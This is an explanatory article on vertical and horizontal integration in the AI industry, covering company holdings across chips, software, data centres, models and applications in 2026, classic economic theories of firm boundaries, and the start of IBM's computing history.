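# Vertical and horizontal integration in the AI industry: chips, software tools, models and applications

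## The layers of the AI industry and the ways they can be joined

Artificial intelligence products are made in several stages, called layers, each of which supplies the next. The layers are designing chips, manufacturing them, writing the software that programs them, running the data centres that house them, training models on them, and building applications. A few companies work in every layer, of which Google is the best known. Others work in only one, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that its customers design. Economists have debated since the 1930s why companies make some inputs themselves and buy others, and the computer industry has shifted between the two arrangements more than once. In AI, the choice affects what products cost, who can enter the business, how fast the technology advances, and how easily a government could supervise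 it.

### One request, from the screen to the chip factory

Suppose someone opens Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, and asks for a summary of a contract. The program on the screen is the application. It adds the request to the earlier conversation and to standing instructions from its maker, and sends all of this text to the model. An application company earns money from subscriptions or advertising. If it has no model of its own, it usually pays a model developer for every token (a word or a piece of one) that goes into or comes out of the model.

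A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for the arithmetic that turns a string of tokens into a prediction of the next one. A model developer spends heavily on training to set those numbers, then sells what the model produces. To run the model, serving software has to split the text into tokens, find chips with enough free memory, and group the request with other people's so that one reading of the parameters serves many users. If the request is to summarize a contract, the software first runs the contract through the model, many tokens at a time. It then produces the summary token by token, with a further pass through the model for each one, and stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Below the serving software, a compiler turns the model's operations into instructions for one kind of chip.

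Companies rarely charge separately for this middle software. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, supplies its own, CUDA, with its chips. Google does much the same with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the head of Google Cloud describing a TPU system as hardware, system software and compilers together. Whoever controls this software still has a lot of influence over which chips a model can run on.

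The work takes place in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and fast links between chips. The links are needed because a large model's parameters do not fit on one chip, so the request runs across several at once. The owner of the data centre sells time on the machines. These contain accelerators, chips built to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of a model's work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and TPUs are both accelerators. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on both, and on Amazon's Trainium, so two people who ask Claude the same question may get their answers from different companies' chips.

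Most companies that design accelerators don't own a factory. They pay TSMC to make their chips and buy memory from firms such as SK Hynix of South Korea. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells.

The number of companies involved in answering one request varies. When someone uses Gemini, Google's chatbot, Google owns everything from the application down to the design of the chip. When someone uses Claude running on a TPU, the application and model belong to Anthropic, and the data centre and chip design belong to Google. Using Claude through Cursor, a popular coding application, adds another company. This was Cursor's maker, Anysphere, until the rocket company SpaceX bought it in June 2026. SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, according to TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models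 to full-stack infrastructure*. A request made in Cursor can therefore go from SpaceX's application to Anthropic's model running in SpaceX's data centre.

### Vertical, horizontal and layered

Google is vertically integrated, meaning that it owns two or more layers. A company integrates backward when it moves towards raw materials, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did when it set out to design a chip with the chip company Broadcom. A company integrates forward when it moves towards the final customer, as Nvidia did when it began to release models.

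Horizontal integration joins companies in the same layer. If two model developers merged, customers would have one fewer developer to choose from, but the merged company would own nothing new in the layers above or below. A weaker form is partial ownership of a competitor, as with Google, which owns one leading model developer, DeepMind, and holds shares in another, Anthropic. Full horizontal mergers have been rare, and *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) found that the companies that dominate a layer had mostly got there through their own growth. ASML, for instance, mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon did not.

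Business writers also use "horizontal" to describe an industry in which most companies keep to one layer and buy from the others, as in the personal computer business of the 1990s, where Intel made processors, Microsoft wrote the operating system and dozens of firms assembled the computers. This sense is close to the opposite of vertical integration and has nothing to do with mergers. "Layered industry" is a safer name because it leaves open how many competitors each layer has. ASML keeps to one layer, making chipmaking machines but no chips, and has a monopoly, while several companies that each own every layer could compete fiercely with one another.

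Whether a purchase counts as vertical integration depends on where one draws the lines between layers. In 2020 Nvidia paid $7 billion for Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centres. Aguirre classes the purchase as conglomerate integration, a move into a complementary product, because customers buy networking alongside chips. Someone who put networking in the data-centre layer would call it vertical.

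### From the open market to ownership

A company can buy an input, own the input's maker, or choose an arrangement in between. These arrangements differ mainly in how much one side can decide for the other, and for how long.

The loosest arrangement is the spot purchase, in which the buyer pays the going price for what it uses and can leave at any time. Anthropic's customers can buy this way, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic itself buys computing capacity under long contracts. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Such a commitment lets the supplier build capacity and the buyer plan on having it, but gives neither company a say in how the other is run.

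Exclusivity goes further because it rules out other partners. In 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, described how Microsoft's partnership required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. That requirement has since ended. An April 2026 article collected for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the partnership "transactional, not exclusive".

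A minority stake gives the investor a share of the partner's gains and sometimes a say in its decisions, but not control. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French model developer, for about 11% of the company and a seat on an advisory committee. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Only a merger or full acquisition puts both layers under one management. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and in June it agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares.

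Aguirre calls the middle of the range "quasi-integration", meaning a minority stake or an exclusive partnership over a key input. If long purchase commitments are included, "integration by contract" is a reasonable name for the group. Companies often use several forms with the same partner. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and is one of its chip suppliers. Contracts are also easier to undo than mergers, as the end of OpenAI's exclusivity shows. An ownership chart therefore understates how closely two layers are connected and makes the gaps between them look more permanent than they are.

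### Who occupied which layers in December 2026

The table covers ten large companies and one independent application company, Perplexity, which runs a search assistant on its own and other developers' models. A year earlier, Cursor's maker would have been the natural choice for the last row.

| Company | Chips | Software between chip and model | Data centres | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
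| Google | Designs TPUs; uses, rents out and sells them | Compilers and frameworks for TPUs | Owns; rents out | Gemini | Search, Workspace, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia | Tools for its own chips | Owns; rents out | Trains its own; resells others' | Alexa, shopping assistant |
| Microsoft | Designs Maia | Tools for its own chips; serving software | Owns; rents out | MAI, Phi; resells others' | Windows, Microsoft 365 |
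| Meta | Designs chips for its own use | Created PyTorch, a free framework | Owns, chiefly for its own use | Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs; sells to all comers | CUDA | Limited; mostly supplies others | Nemotron, open-weight | Some industrial software |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, designed with Broadcom | Triton, a free programming language for GPUs | Rents; builds with partners | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
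| Anthropic | Small design team | For its own use | Rents; plans its own | Claude | Claude, Claude Code |
| SpaceX | Buys from Nvidia | For its own use | Owns Colossus; rents out | Grok | X, Grok, Cursor |
| Huawei | Designs Ascend | Tools and framework for Ascend | Owns; rents out | Pangu | Phone assistant |
| TSMC | Manufactures others' designs | None | None for sale | None | None |
| Perplexity | None | For its own use | Rents | Adapts open-weight models; buys others' | Search assistant |

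Several entries reflect recent or limited activity. Anthropic's chip design team had 15 people in November 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the company's stock-market filing to report that its own data centres are still plans. The rows are also not independent, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested or promised to invest in Anthropic (Nolan, 2026).

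Two companies can fill the same cell for different reasons. Google designs chips mainly for its own models and products, and its chief executive credits a "full-stack approach" for growth across the business (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Amazon's chips are a hedge; *Alphabet and Amazon Custom Silicon* (Sirois, 2026) contrasts Google's bet on owning every layer with Amazon's aim of profiting whichever model prevails. OpenAI is active in nearly every column, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2026 that the company could not do everything and should be a platform on which others build applications. 字母榜's *全栈AI，其实是个陷阱？* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks whether full-stack AI is a trap, discusses that remark alongside OpenAI's reach from chips to consumer products.

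There is no agreed list of layers, and how many a company appears to span depends on the list used. TechTalks counts four (hardware, computing clusters, models and applications) and places Google in all of them. In NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, chief executive Jensen Huang describes a "five-layer cake" that begins with energy. The BIS economists leave energy out and give training data its own layer. Aguirre separates chip design from manufacture and adds lithography machines below that. In his table, neither Google nor any other American company appears in the bottom two layers. TechTalks concludes that a company cannot survive in a single layer and that the winner will be whoever integrates the most. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the success of TSMC and ASML, which each operate in one layer of Aguirre's list but are grouped together under "hardware"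 in a four-layer list.

Aguirre's May 2024 map is now useful mainly as history. He profiled 25 companies, examined all 300 pairs of them, and listed about 80 mergers and acquisitions worth over $100 million. Nine of the 25 operated in more than one of his five markets. He left out companies based mainly in China, including Huawei. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared only as model developers. Google and Nvidia were the only designers of leading accelerators, and only Nvidia sold them on the open market. Two and a half years later, OpenAI has a chip, xAI belongs to a company that rents out computing power, and Google sells TPU systems to outside customers.

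*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a BIS bulletin, covers the 20 largest AI firms and counts each as active in a layer if it sold something there or built it for internal use. Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were active in most or all of the five layers, as were Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix were specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic led in models but sold little in computing or cloud services. The seven most valuable firms, all American and publicly listed, were together worth more than twice as much as the other thirteen.

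Frost and his co-authors then used a language model to read the business descriptions in the listed American firms' annual reports from 2000 onwards. The average firm worked in two of the five layers in the early 2000s and in three to four by 2020–24. The same firms took part in nearly 70% of recent deals in AI models and about 15% of those in computing hardware.

The paper concludes that "scope and scale go together". The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence about cause than it may seem. The firms were chosen for their size at the end of 2025 and then studied backwards, so the sample omits companies that expanded into more layers and failed, as well as specialists that were bought by larger firms. Most of the firms in the sample were already rich before the present wave of AI, and a rich company can afford to enter new layers whether or not doing so is profitable. The valuations also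 cover whole firms, so Apple's includes its iPhone business.

### The industry as a network

A table of layers does not show which organisations deal with each other. Cen and colleagues set out to record these relationships and published the result in November 2026. They began with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Huawei and Nvidia. A program searched Google for each developer's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "acquisition", repeating the search for every month from November 2022. It also searched three news sites, and saved the text of the pages it could open. A language model then read each document twice. It listed every pair of organisations with a relationship and labelled the kind of relationship (such as investment, supply or ownership), the direction in which goods or money moved, and whether the deal was in force or only proposed.

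By October 2026 this had turned more than 13,000 public documents into a network of about 9,700 actors. Most of the analysis covers only the 4,520 actors with at least three mentions and the 37,472 ties between them. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available. The labelling therefore looks reliable, though there are doubts about other parts of the study.

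Which company comes first depends on the measure. Google has the most ties, 1,345, ahead of Nvidia with 1,163 and Microsoft with 1,031. It also leads on betweenness, which measures how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. OpenAI is first on PageRank, which gives more weight to ties with actors that are themselves well connected. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817 to Google's 1,773.

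The study also used SpringRank, which, unlike these four measures, puts suppliers in order. It places every actor on a vertical scale so that suppliers sit, as far as possible, one step above their customers, and it can handle loops, where A supplies B and B supplies A. TSMC ranks highest, with a score of 1.60, though it has only 158 ties. Groq, a chip company, and Crusoe, which builds data centres, come next. The buyers at the bottom include the United States, India and American federal agencies. TSMC ranks first because its recorded ties run almost entirely one way, to companies that go on to supply others. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone, but it ranks lower because it buys from TSMC.

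The choice of starting points affects both kinds of ranking. The fifteen companies with the most ties were all among the 36 starting points. Cen and colleagues say that coverage is densest around large model developers, which must partly explain Google's lead over companies such as Broadcom. The bias also affects the two ends of the SpringRank scale. None of the six highest or six lowest actors was a starting point, and the searches tend to find such actors through their dealings with model developers. They therefore cover TSMC's customers but miss most of its suppliers, and ASML, which ought to rank above TSMC, is not in the top six. TSMC does sit far upstream, as the route of a single request showed, but the exact order at the top deserves little weight. The searches were also run in English from San Francisco, which made them poorly suited to finding Huawei's suppliers and customers.

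The same caution applies to the study's figures on concentration, which measure shares of reported relationships, not sales. The most connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the ties. In chips and computing, ties among the 740 companies are as concentrated as if 18 companies held equal shares; in models, with 1,204 companies, the equivalent number is 28. According to the study, sales would probably show more concentration. The difference can be very large. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 90%, and by the same calculation, a market in which one company has 90% of sales has the equivalent of little more than one company.

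## Economic reasons to combine layers or keep them apart, 1937 to 2003

Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips but writes the software for them itself, and a good theory of integration should explain both choices. Ronald Coase, a British economist, proposed the first general theory in 1937. Later economists mostly accepted his starting point but disagreed about which costs matter most, so their theories sometimes imply opposite structures for the same industry.

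### The cost of using a market

Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices. If a kind of labour earns more in one trade than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that workers inside a company change departments because a manager orders them to, not in response to prices. If prices can coordinate production without managers, it is odd that so much of the economy consists of managed organisations.

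Coase's explanation was that using a market costs money. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract can replace many short ones, but buyers know less about what they will want further in the future. The two sides therefore agree on limits and let the buyer decide the details later. Coase called the relationship a firm when the buyer directs the supplier's work in this way. He expected this more often with labour than with goods, because a buyer of goods can usually state the main points in advance. Computing capacity is between the two. A model developer can specify a number of chips and a delivery date, but may not know which chip it will want in three years.

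Companies save these costs, but Coase argued that organising has costs of its own, which rise as a company takes on more. This was his explanation for why a single company does not run the whole economy. As a company grows, its managers make more mistakes about where to put resources, and it may have to pay more for some inputs, such as able people who would rather run a small business than a department. A company therefore grows until one more transaction costs as much to handle inside as it would in the market or in another company. It reaches that point sooner when its transactions are spread over a wider area, are more varied, or involve prices that change often.

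Technology can lead firms to do more work themselves or to buy more from others. Coase thought the telephone would enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to manage, but he added in a footnote that it would shrink them if it did even more to reduce the cost of buying from others. An application company that can buy a model's output at a published price per token, without negotiating, has less reason to train its own model. Sales taxes also encourage integration because they apply to sales between companies but not to transfers within one, although Coase doubted that taxes explained why firms exist.

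Economists can't read transaction costs off a company's accounts, so the theory is hard to refute. Whatever boundary a company chooses, an economist can say afterwards that it was the cheapest. To make useful predictions, economists need a way to tell in advance which transactions will be expensive, and Coase gave only hints about how to do that.

### Two markups instead of one

Double marginalization is a more exact argument because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose customers will buy Q units of an AI application at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to produce. A company that owns both the model and the application makes a profit of (100 − Q − 20) × Q, which is largest when Q is 40. The company therefore charges 60 and makes a profit of 1,600.

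Now suppose the model developer and the application company are separate, and neither has competitors. The developer bears the cost of 20 per unit and charges the application company w per unit. The application company earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, so it earns the most by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The developer anticipates this and chooses w to maximize (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which gives w = 60. The application company then sells 20 units at 80. The developer earns 800 and the application company 400, for a total of 1,200.

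Together, the two companies earn 400 less than a single company would have, and customers get half as much at a higher price. This happens because the application company, when it raises its price, ignores the profit that the developer loses on the units no longer sold.

Longer chains do worse, because each added layer halves the number of units sold. The last seller in the chain buys (100 − w)/2 units, so the seller above it faces the demand curve w = 100 − 2Q, which is twice as steep as the original. If that seller pays v for its own input, it maximizes its profit where v = 100 − 4Q, and this becomes the demand curve for the next seller up. Each layer doubles the number in front of Q. The company at the top has a cost of 20, so with n layers 100 − 2^n × Q = 20, and the chain sells 80/2^n units. Linnemer (*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, 2022) derived a general formula for n successive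 monopolists, which gives the same result for a straight-line demand curve. The last column of the table uses the same formulas for companies that all choose their prices at the same time.

| Layers with a monopolist | Units sold | Final price | Combined profit | Units sold if all set prices at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 700 | 20 |
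| 4 | 5 | 95 | 375 | 16 |

Economists usually credit the idea to Joseph Spengler's 1950 article on vertical integration and antitrust policy. Linnemer traces it to 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot analysed separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc for brass. A year later Charles Ellet, an American engineer, calculated that dividing a canal or railway line between two owners would raise the toll by a third. Both assumed that the sellers set prices simultaneously, which does less damage than setting them one after the other unless demand has an unusual shape. Spengler gave a numerical example but no formal proof. He added the legal conclusion that courts should not treat vertical integration as illegal in itself.

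The two companies can also avoid the loss without merging. The developer could sell at its cost of 20 per unit and charge a fixed fee as well. The application company would then choose the integrated company's price of 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both companies better off than before. Competition in either layer also works. If many application companies compete, they resell at the price they pay, so the developer sets the price that final customers pay and chooses 60. If developers compete instead, the application company pays 20 and charges 60 itself. In both cases one monopoly markup remains. Competition in both layers would lower the price to 20 and raise sales to 80.

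The extent of double marginalization therefore depends on how many layers have market power, which may be far fewer than the total number of layers. It also depends on contracts. Under a purchase commitment like Anthropic's with its cloud suppliers, an extra hour of computing within the committed amount adds nothing to the bill, so the contract works partly like a fixed fee. Such contracts leave little double marginalization for a merger between the companies to remove.

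A merger can even raise prices. Linnemer cites a 1991 result by the economist Michael Salinger about a seller that stocks two competing products and merges with the maker of one. The merged company earns more on its own product, so it has a reason to raise the rival product's price and steer customers to its own. With less competition from the rival, it can raise the price of its own product too. A 2020 empirical study by Luco and Marshall supported the prediction. A cloud company that resells several developers' models and buys one of the developers would have the same incentive.

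### Specialists need enough customers

Spengler's reasoning applies to an industry of any age, but Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, argued that an industry's age and size matter a great deal. The title comes from Adam Smith, who observed that Scottish Highlanders had to do their own baking and brewing because they had too few neighbours to support a baker or a brewer.

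Stigler treated a company as a collection of functions. Some cost less per unit as their scale grows, and others cost more. The functions with rising costs limit how much the whole company can produce, so it performs those with falling costs on too small a scale. A specialist serving several companies could do that work for less, but a young industry may not have enough of it to keep a specialist in business. As the industry grows, companies hand the work over to a specialist. The first specialist has no competitors, but it cannot charge more than its customers would spend on doing the work themselves, and further growth attracts competitors. If the industry later shrinks, the specialists close and the surviving companies have to take the work back.

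The size of each buyer matters. Suppose that designing an accelerator costs $500 million. If ten model developers each designed their own and needed 50,000 chips apiece, each would spend $10,000 per chip on design, whereas one specialist supplying all ten would spend $1,000. But a single company that needed 500,000 chips would also spend $1,000 per chip designing its own. A very large industry can therefore stay integrated if it consists of a few big companies.

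Stigler acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He compared two surveys of American manufacturing companies. In 1919, 13% of the companies owned plants that made successive products, with one plant's output serving as the next one's raw material. In 1937, 10% did. However, companies with several plants had probably become more important by then, so integrated companies may still have produced a larger share of total output.

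Stigler's histories of single trades are more persuasive. Early American cotton mills built their own machinery, and independent machine makers took over as the industry grew. These makers later stopped producing locomotives and machine tools, but when the cotton market declined in the 1920s they diversified again, into products such as oil burners and refrigerators. In Birmingham, the centre of the world's small-arms trade in 1860, a master gun-maker seldom owned a workshop. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from separate manufacturers and passed them through a long series of independent craftsmen. Stigler remarked in a footnote that American production methods later transformed the trade, and that Birmingham's arrangement had probably made technical experiments difficult. A network of specialists may therefore have trouble redesigning a product that it makes very well.

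He also listed reasons for integration unrelated to growth. German steelmakers bought coal mines to escape a coal cartel's prices. American companies merged with suppliers during and after the Second World War because price controls applied to sales between companies. Integration can also make entry harder, since a newcomer must then master several stages at once. It can also lead to foreclosure, in which an integrated supplier denies rivals an input or gives them a worse one.

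*Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed Stigler's prediction in a formal model, provided that firms compete and can enter freely. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (De Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2005) showed that an industry may stay integrated even when specialization would be more efficient, because companies fail to coordinate. For instance, a specialist might wait for customers to close their in-house departments while the customers wait for a reliable specialist.

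### Hold-up

Competition among suppliers protects a buyer until one supplier makes an investment that is useful mainly to that buyer. The American economist Oliver Williamson developed this point in several works from 1971 onwards. Klein, Crawford and Alchian illustrated it with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978).

A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer nearby would pay only $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and offer $3,600. The printer would lose $1,900 a day by accepting, but has no better choice. The publisher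 could capture up to $2,000 a day this way, the difference between the agreed price and the next-best offer. Without the second customer, it could capture up to $3,000.

The printer can also exploit the newspaper's daily deadline by inventing a breakdown and asking for more money. This can happen even if neither side was a monopolist at the start and many printers competed for the contract.

The risk of hold-up is costly even if nobody attempts it, because companies that fear it keep spare equipment, hold larger stocks, or choose general-purpose machines over better specialized ones. A model developer protects itself in a similar way when it pays engineers to make its models run on several makers' chips.

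Contracts can help in two ways. A court can enforce written promises, though lawsuits are slow and no contract covers everything. A company may also behave well to keep future business, if that business is worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and his co-authors argued that both remedies become more expensive as an investment becomes more specialized, because the reward for cheating grows. They assumed that the cost of running a larger company does not rise as much. Integration should therefore be more common where assets are worth much less to anyone else.

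Publishing seemed to fit the theory. Newspapers generally owned their presses, but book publishers generally did not, because book printing can be delayed and any press in the country can do it. Oil companies often shared ownership of the pipelines that connected particular wells to particular refineries. By the same reasoning, they had little need to own tankers, which can serve any customer. Natural-gas pipelines were a partial exception because separate companies often owned them. Klein and colleagues suggested that price regulation may have prevented hold-up there and so taken the place of integration.

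Their most famous case is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 General Motors took a 60% stake in Fisher, and the two companies signed a ten-year contract. General Motors promised to buy nearly all its closed metal bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could safely buy the special presses. The price was Fisher's cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply, Fisher produced far more bodies from each unit of capital, and General Motors thought the price too high. It also complained that Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. The majority stake did not settle the dispute, apparently because the Fisher brothers had stayed in control, and General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.

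Historians and economists have since disputed this account. Coase argued in 2000 that Fisher had not held up General Motors. Klein, who had returned to the case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), defended his reading again in 2000. The comparison between newspapers and books is better evidence, because it covers many companies and does not depend on what one company's managers intended.

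### What an owner can decide

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that these arguments do not explain why a merger would reduce cheating. If the owner of an independent supplier cheats out of self-interest, he is just as self-interested once a buyer acquires his company and he becomes an employee. If mergers always reduced cheating, a buyer could acquire every supplier, leave each manager in place and pay him his subsidiary's profits, and nothing would limit how large companies became.

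Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants more copies of a book than it ordered, and the contract does not mention a second printing, whoever owns the press decides whether to print them. Grossman and Hart called such powers residual rights of control. A merger transfers them from one side to the other, so one side always loses the control that the other gains.

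The model has two periods. In the first, the managers of two firms each make investments that no contract can specify, such as effort spent building a good organisation. In the second, they decide how to use the assets. If they cannot agree, each owner uses its own assets as it likes. In the model they do agree, because both know all the facts and bargaining costs nothing, and they split the gain from agreement equally. Production in the second period is therefore efficient. All the waste comes from the first period, when each manager's investment depends partly on what would happen if the talks broke down.

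In an example with invented numbers, a printer can spend 30 learning to run a press better, which would add 50 to the value of its business with a publisher. If the printer owns the press, the skill would also add 40 to what it could earn without the publisher. Under an equal split, its return is half of 50 plus half of 40, or 45, so it invests. If the publisher owns the press, the printer can earn nothing from the skill without the publisher's consent. Its return is then half of 50, or 25, so it does not invest, although the two companies together would have gained 20. Owning the press does, however, give the publisher more reason to invest in its own part of the business.

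One company should own both sets of assets when its investments matter much more than the other company's. If both companies' investments matter, separate ownership is better because each then invests a moderate amount. Integration may also lead the controlling company to invest too much.

Grossman and Hart tested the idea on American insurance, where either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of customers. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance. Customers renew car or fire policies often, and good service from the agent helps keep them. An agent without the list could do this work and then lose the reward if the insurer raised its prices. A life policy lasts for many years whatever the agent does, so the agent's effort matters less and there is less reason for the agent to own the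 list. The model fits this evidence well, but the evidence comes from one industry, and the model leaves out reputation, which matters in long relationships.

They also pointed out that a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer can hardly get more out of the lawyer than before, because the main asset is the lawyer's own skill. Similarly, a company that buys a model developer for its researchers acquires the computers and the parameters, but the researchers can resign.

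### Parts that can change separately

These theories address who should own the parts of a product with a given design. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School studied the design itself in *Design Rules* (2000). They called a product modular if designers can replace one part without changing the others, as long as each part follows agreed rules about how it connects.

Their central argument is that modules are like financial options. An option gives its holder the right to do something without the obligation to do it. Similarly, a designer who develops a new version of a module can keep the old one if the new one turns out worse, and loses only the money spent on the attempt.

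Suppose that redesigning a whole system changes its value by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The designers keep improvements and discard failures, so on average they gain about 0.4 times the standard deviation, or 4.

If designers instead split the system into four equal modules and redesign each one independently, the modules' variances add up to the variance of the whole. The whole system has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 100, so each module has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The option on each module is worth about 2, and the four together are worth 8, twice as much as before. In general, splitting a system into m modules multiplies the option value by the square root of m, so the options on sixteen modules would be worth four times as much as the option on one indivisible system.

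Modularity is valuable because it lets designers choose which changes to keep. They can adopt a better memory chip and reject a worse processor, whereas in an indivisible system they have to accept or reject all the changes together. Several companies can also attempt the same module at once, and the user can pick the best result.

The advantage is smaller than this doubling if the four redesigns tend to succeed or fail together, because choosing among them separately then gains less. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the interfaces, which includes writing the connection rules before the modules exist, testing that the parts work together, and losing some performance where the rules constrain the design. In this example, splitting the system is worthwhile only if these costs total less than 4. It is least worthwhile when the best improvements come from co-design, which changes two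 layers together.

A modular product can come from a single company, which could own all four modules and still replace them one at a time. Modularity makes a layered industry possible and lets outsiders contribute, but explaining why the modules should have different owners requires one of the other arguments.

### When a product is good enough

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen, also of Harvard Business School, and Michael Raynor argued that integrated companies do better while a product performs worse than customers want. At that stage companies compete by improving performance, and engineers need the freedom to change several parts at once, which standard interfaces take away. Eventually the product becomes better than most customers need, and they stop paying for further improvement and choose on price, convenience or the chance to combine parts to suit themselves.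 Companies that specialize in one module can then sacrifice a little performance and still win.

Christensen and Raynor added that when this happens, profits shift from companies that assemble standard parts to those that make whichever part still limits performance. A layered industry can therefore have very profitable companies in some layers and hardly any profit in others.

The main problem with the theory is that it is hard to decide what counts as good enough. Analysts can often tell only after modular companies have won, which makes the explanation circular. Customers also differ, and their expectations rise as products improve. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2013 that people who buy a product for their own use care about how pleasant it is to use, which is hard to improve beyond what they want. If so, an integrated company can keep its advantage indefinitely. Christensen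 also tended to treat integrated design and integrated ownership as the same thing, although two independent companies can design their products together under a contract. Much of his evidence came from cases he selected, often from computing, rather than from a representative group of industries.

The historian Alfred Chandler described how large integrated corporations came to dominate American business in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, observed that many industries had since split up again, and described Chandler's corporations as a temporary episode in the longer growth of specialization that Smith had identified. This broadly agrees with Stigler, but a general trend towards specialization is not enough to determine whether larger markets, better products or cheaper contracts caused it.

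### The conditions under which each theory predicts integration

Some conditions in this table are easy to check from outside, because markups appear in company accounts and a large buyer's demand for chips is often public. The investments Grossman and Hart described are the hardest to observe, because their theory concerns efforts that even the two companies cannot write into a contract.

| Theory | Integration is likely when | Separation is likely when |
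|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | The buyer cannot say in advance what it will need | The product is standard and has a published price |
| Double marginalization | Sellers in both layers have high markups and charge by the unit | One layer is competitive, or contracts include a fixed fee |
| Specialization | The industry is young or shrinking, or one buyer is large enough to reach full scale alone | The industry is growing and has many buyers of moderate size |
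| Hold-up | An investment would lose most of its value with another partner | Other customers would pay nearly as much, or reputation matters more than a single gain |
| Property rights | One side's investments matter much more than the other's | Both sides' investments matter |
| Modular design | The best improvements change several parts at once | Interfaces are cheap and each part can improve independently |
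| Christensen's claim | Customers will still pay for better performance | Customers choose on price or convenience |

Stigler and Christensen both predict that a typical industry will start with integrated companies and move to specialists later. Their predictions differ for an industry that, like AI in the 2020s, has grown very large while its customers still want a much better product. Stigler's argument then favours specialists, unless a few buyers are big enough to do without them, while Christensen's favours integrated companies.

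## From complete IBM systems to the layered PC industry, 1964 to 2001

In 1965 a business could get a computer, its programs and the people to install it from one company, IBM. Thirty years later most businesses were buying personal computers (PCs) from an industry divided into layers, in which Intel made processors, Microsoft made operating systems and other companies assembled the machines. Stigler's and Christensen's theories both fit this change, but IBM resisted part of it and nearly reversed it, and two of the new layers soon each had a dominant company.

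### IBM sells complete systems

IBM made its money from hardware and gave programs away to attract buyers. Its customers shared the programs they wrote, which added to a large free library, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. IBM also included training and engineering help with the machine. An independent software company therefore had to charge for something its customers could often get for free.

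IBM's greatest strength was its sales force. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how salespeople learned what corporate customers wanted and helped decide which of IBM's technical projects reached the market. IBM was rarely first with an invention and usually waited until customers needed one before adding it to its systems.

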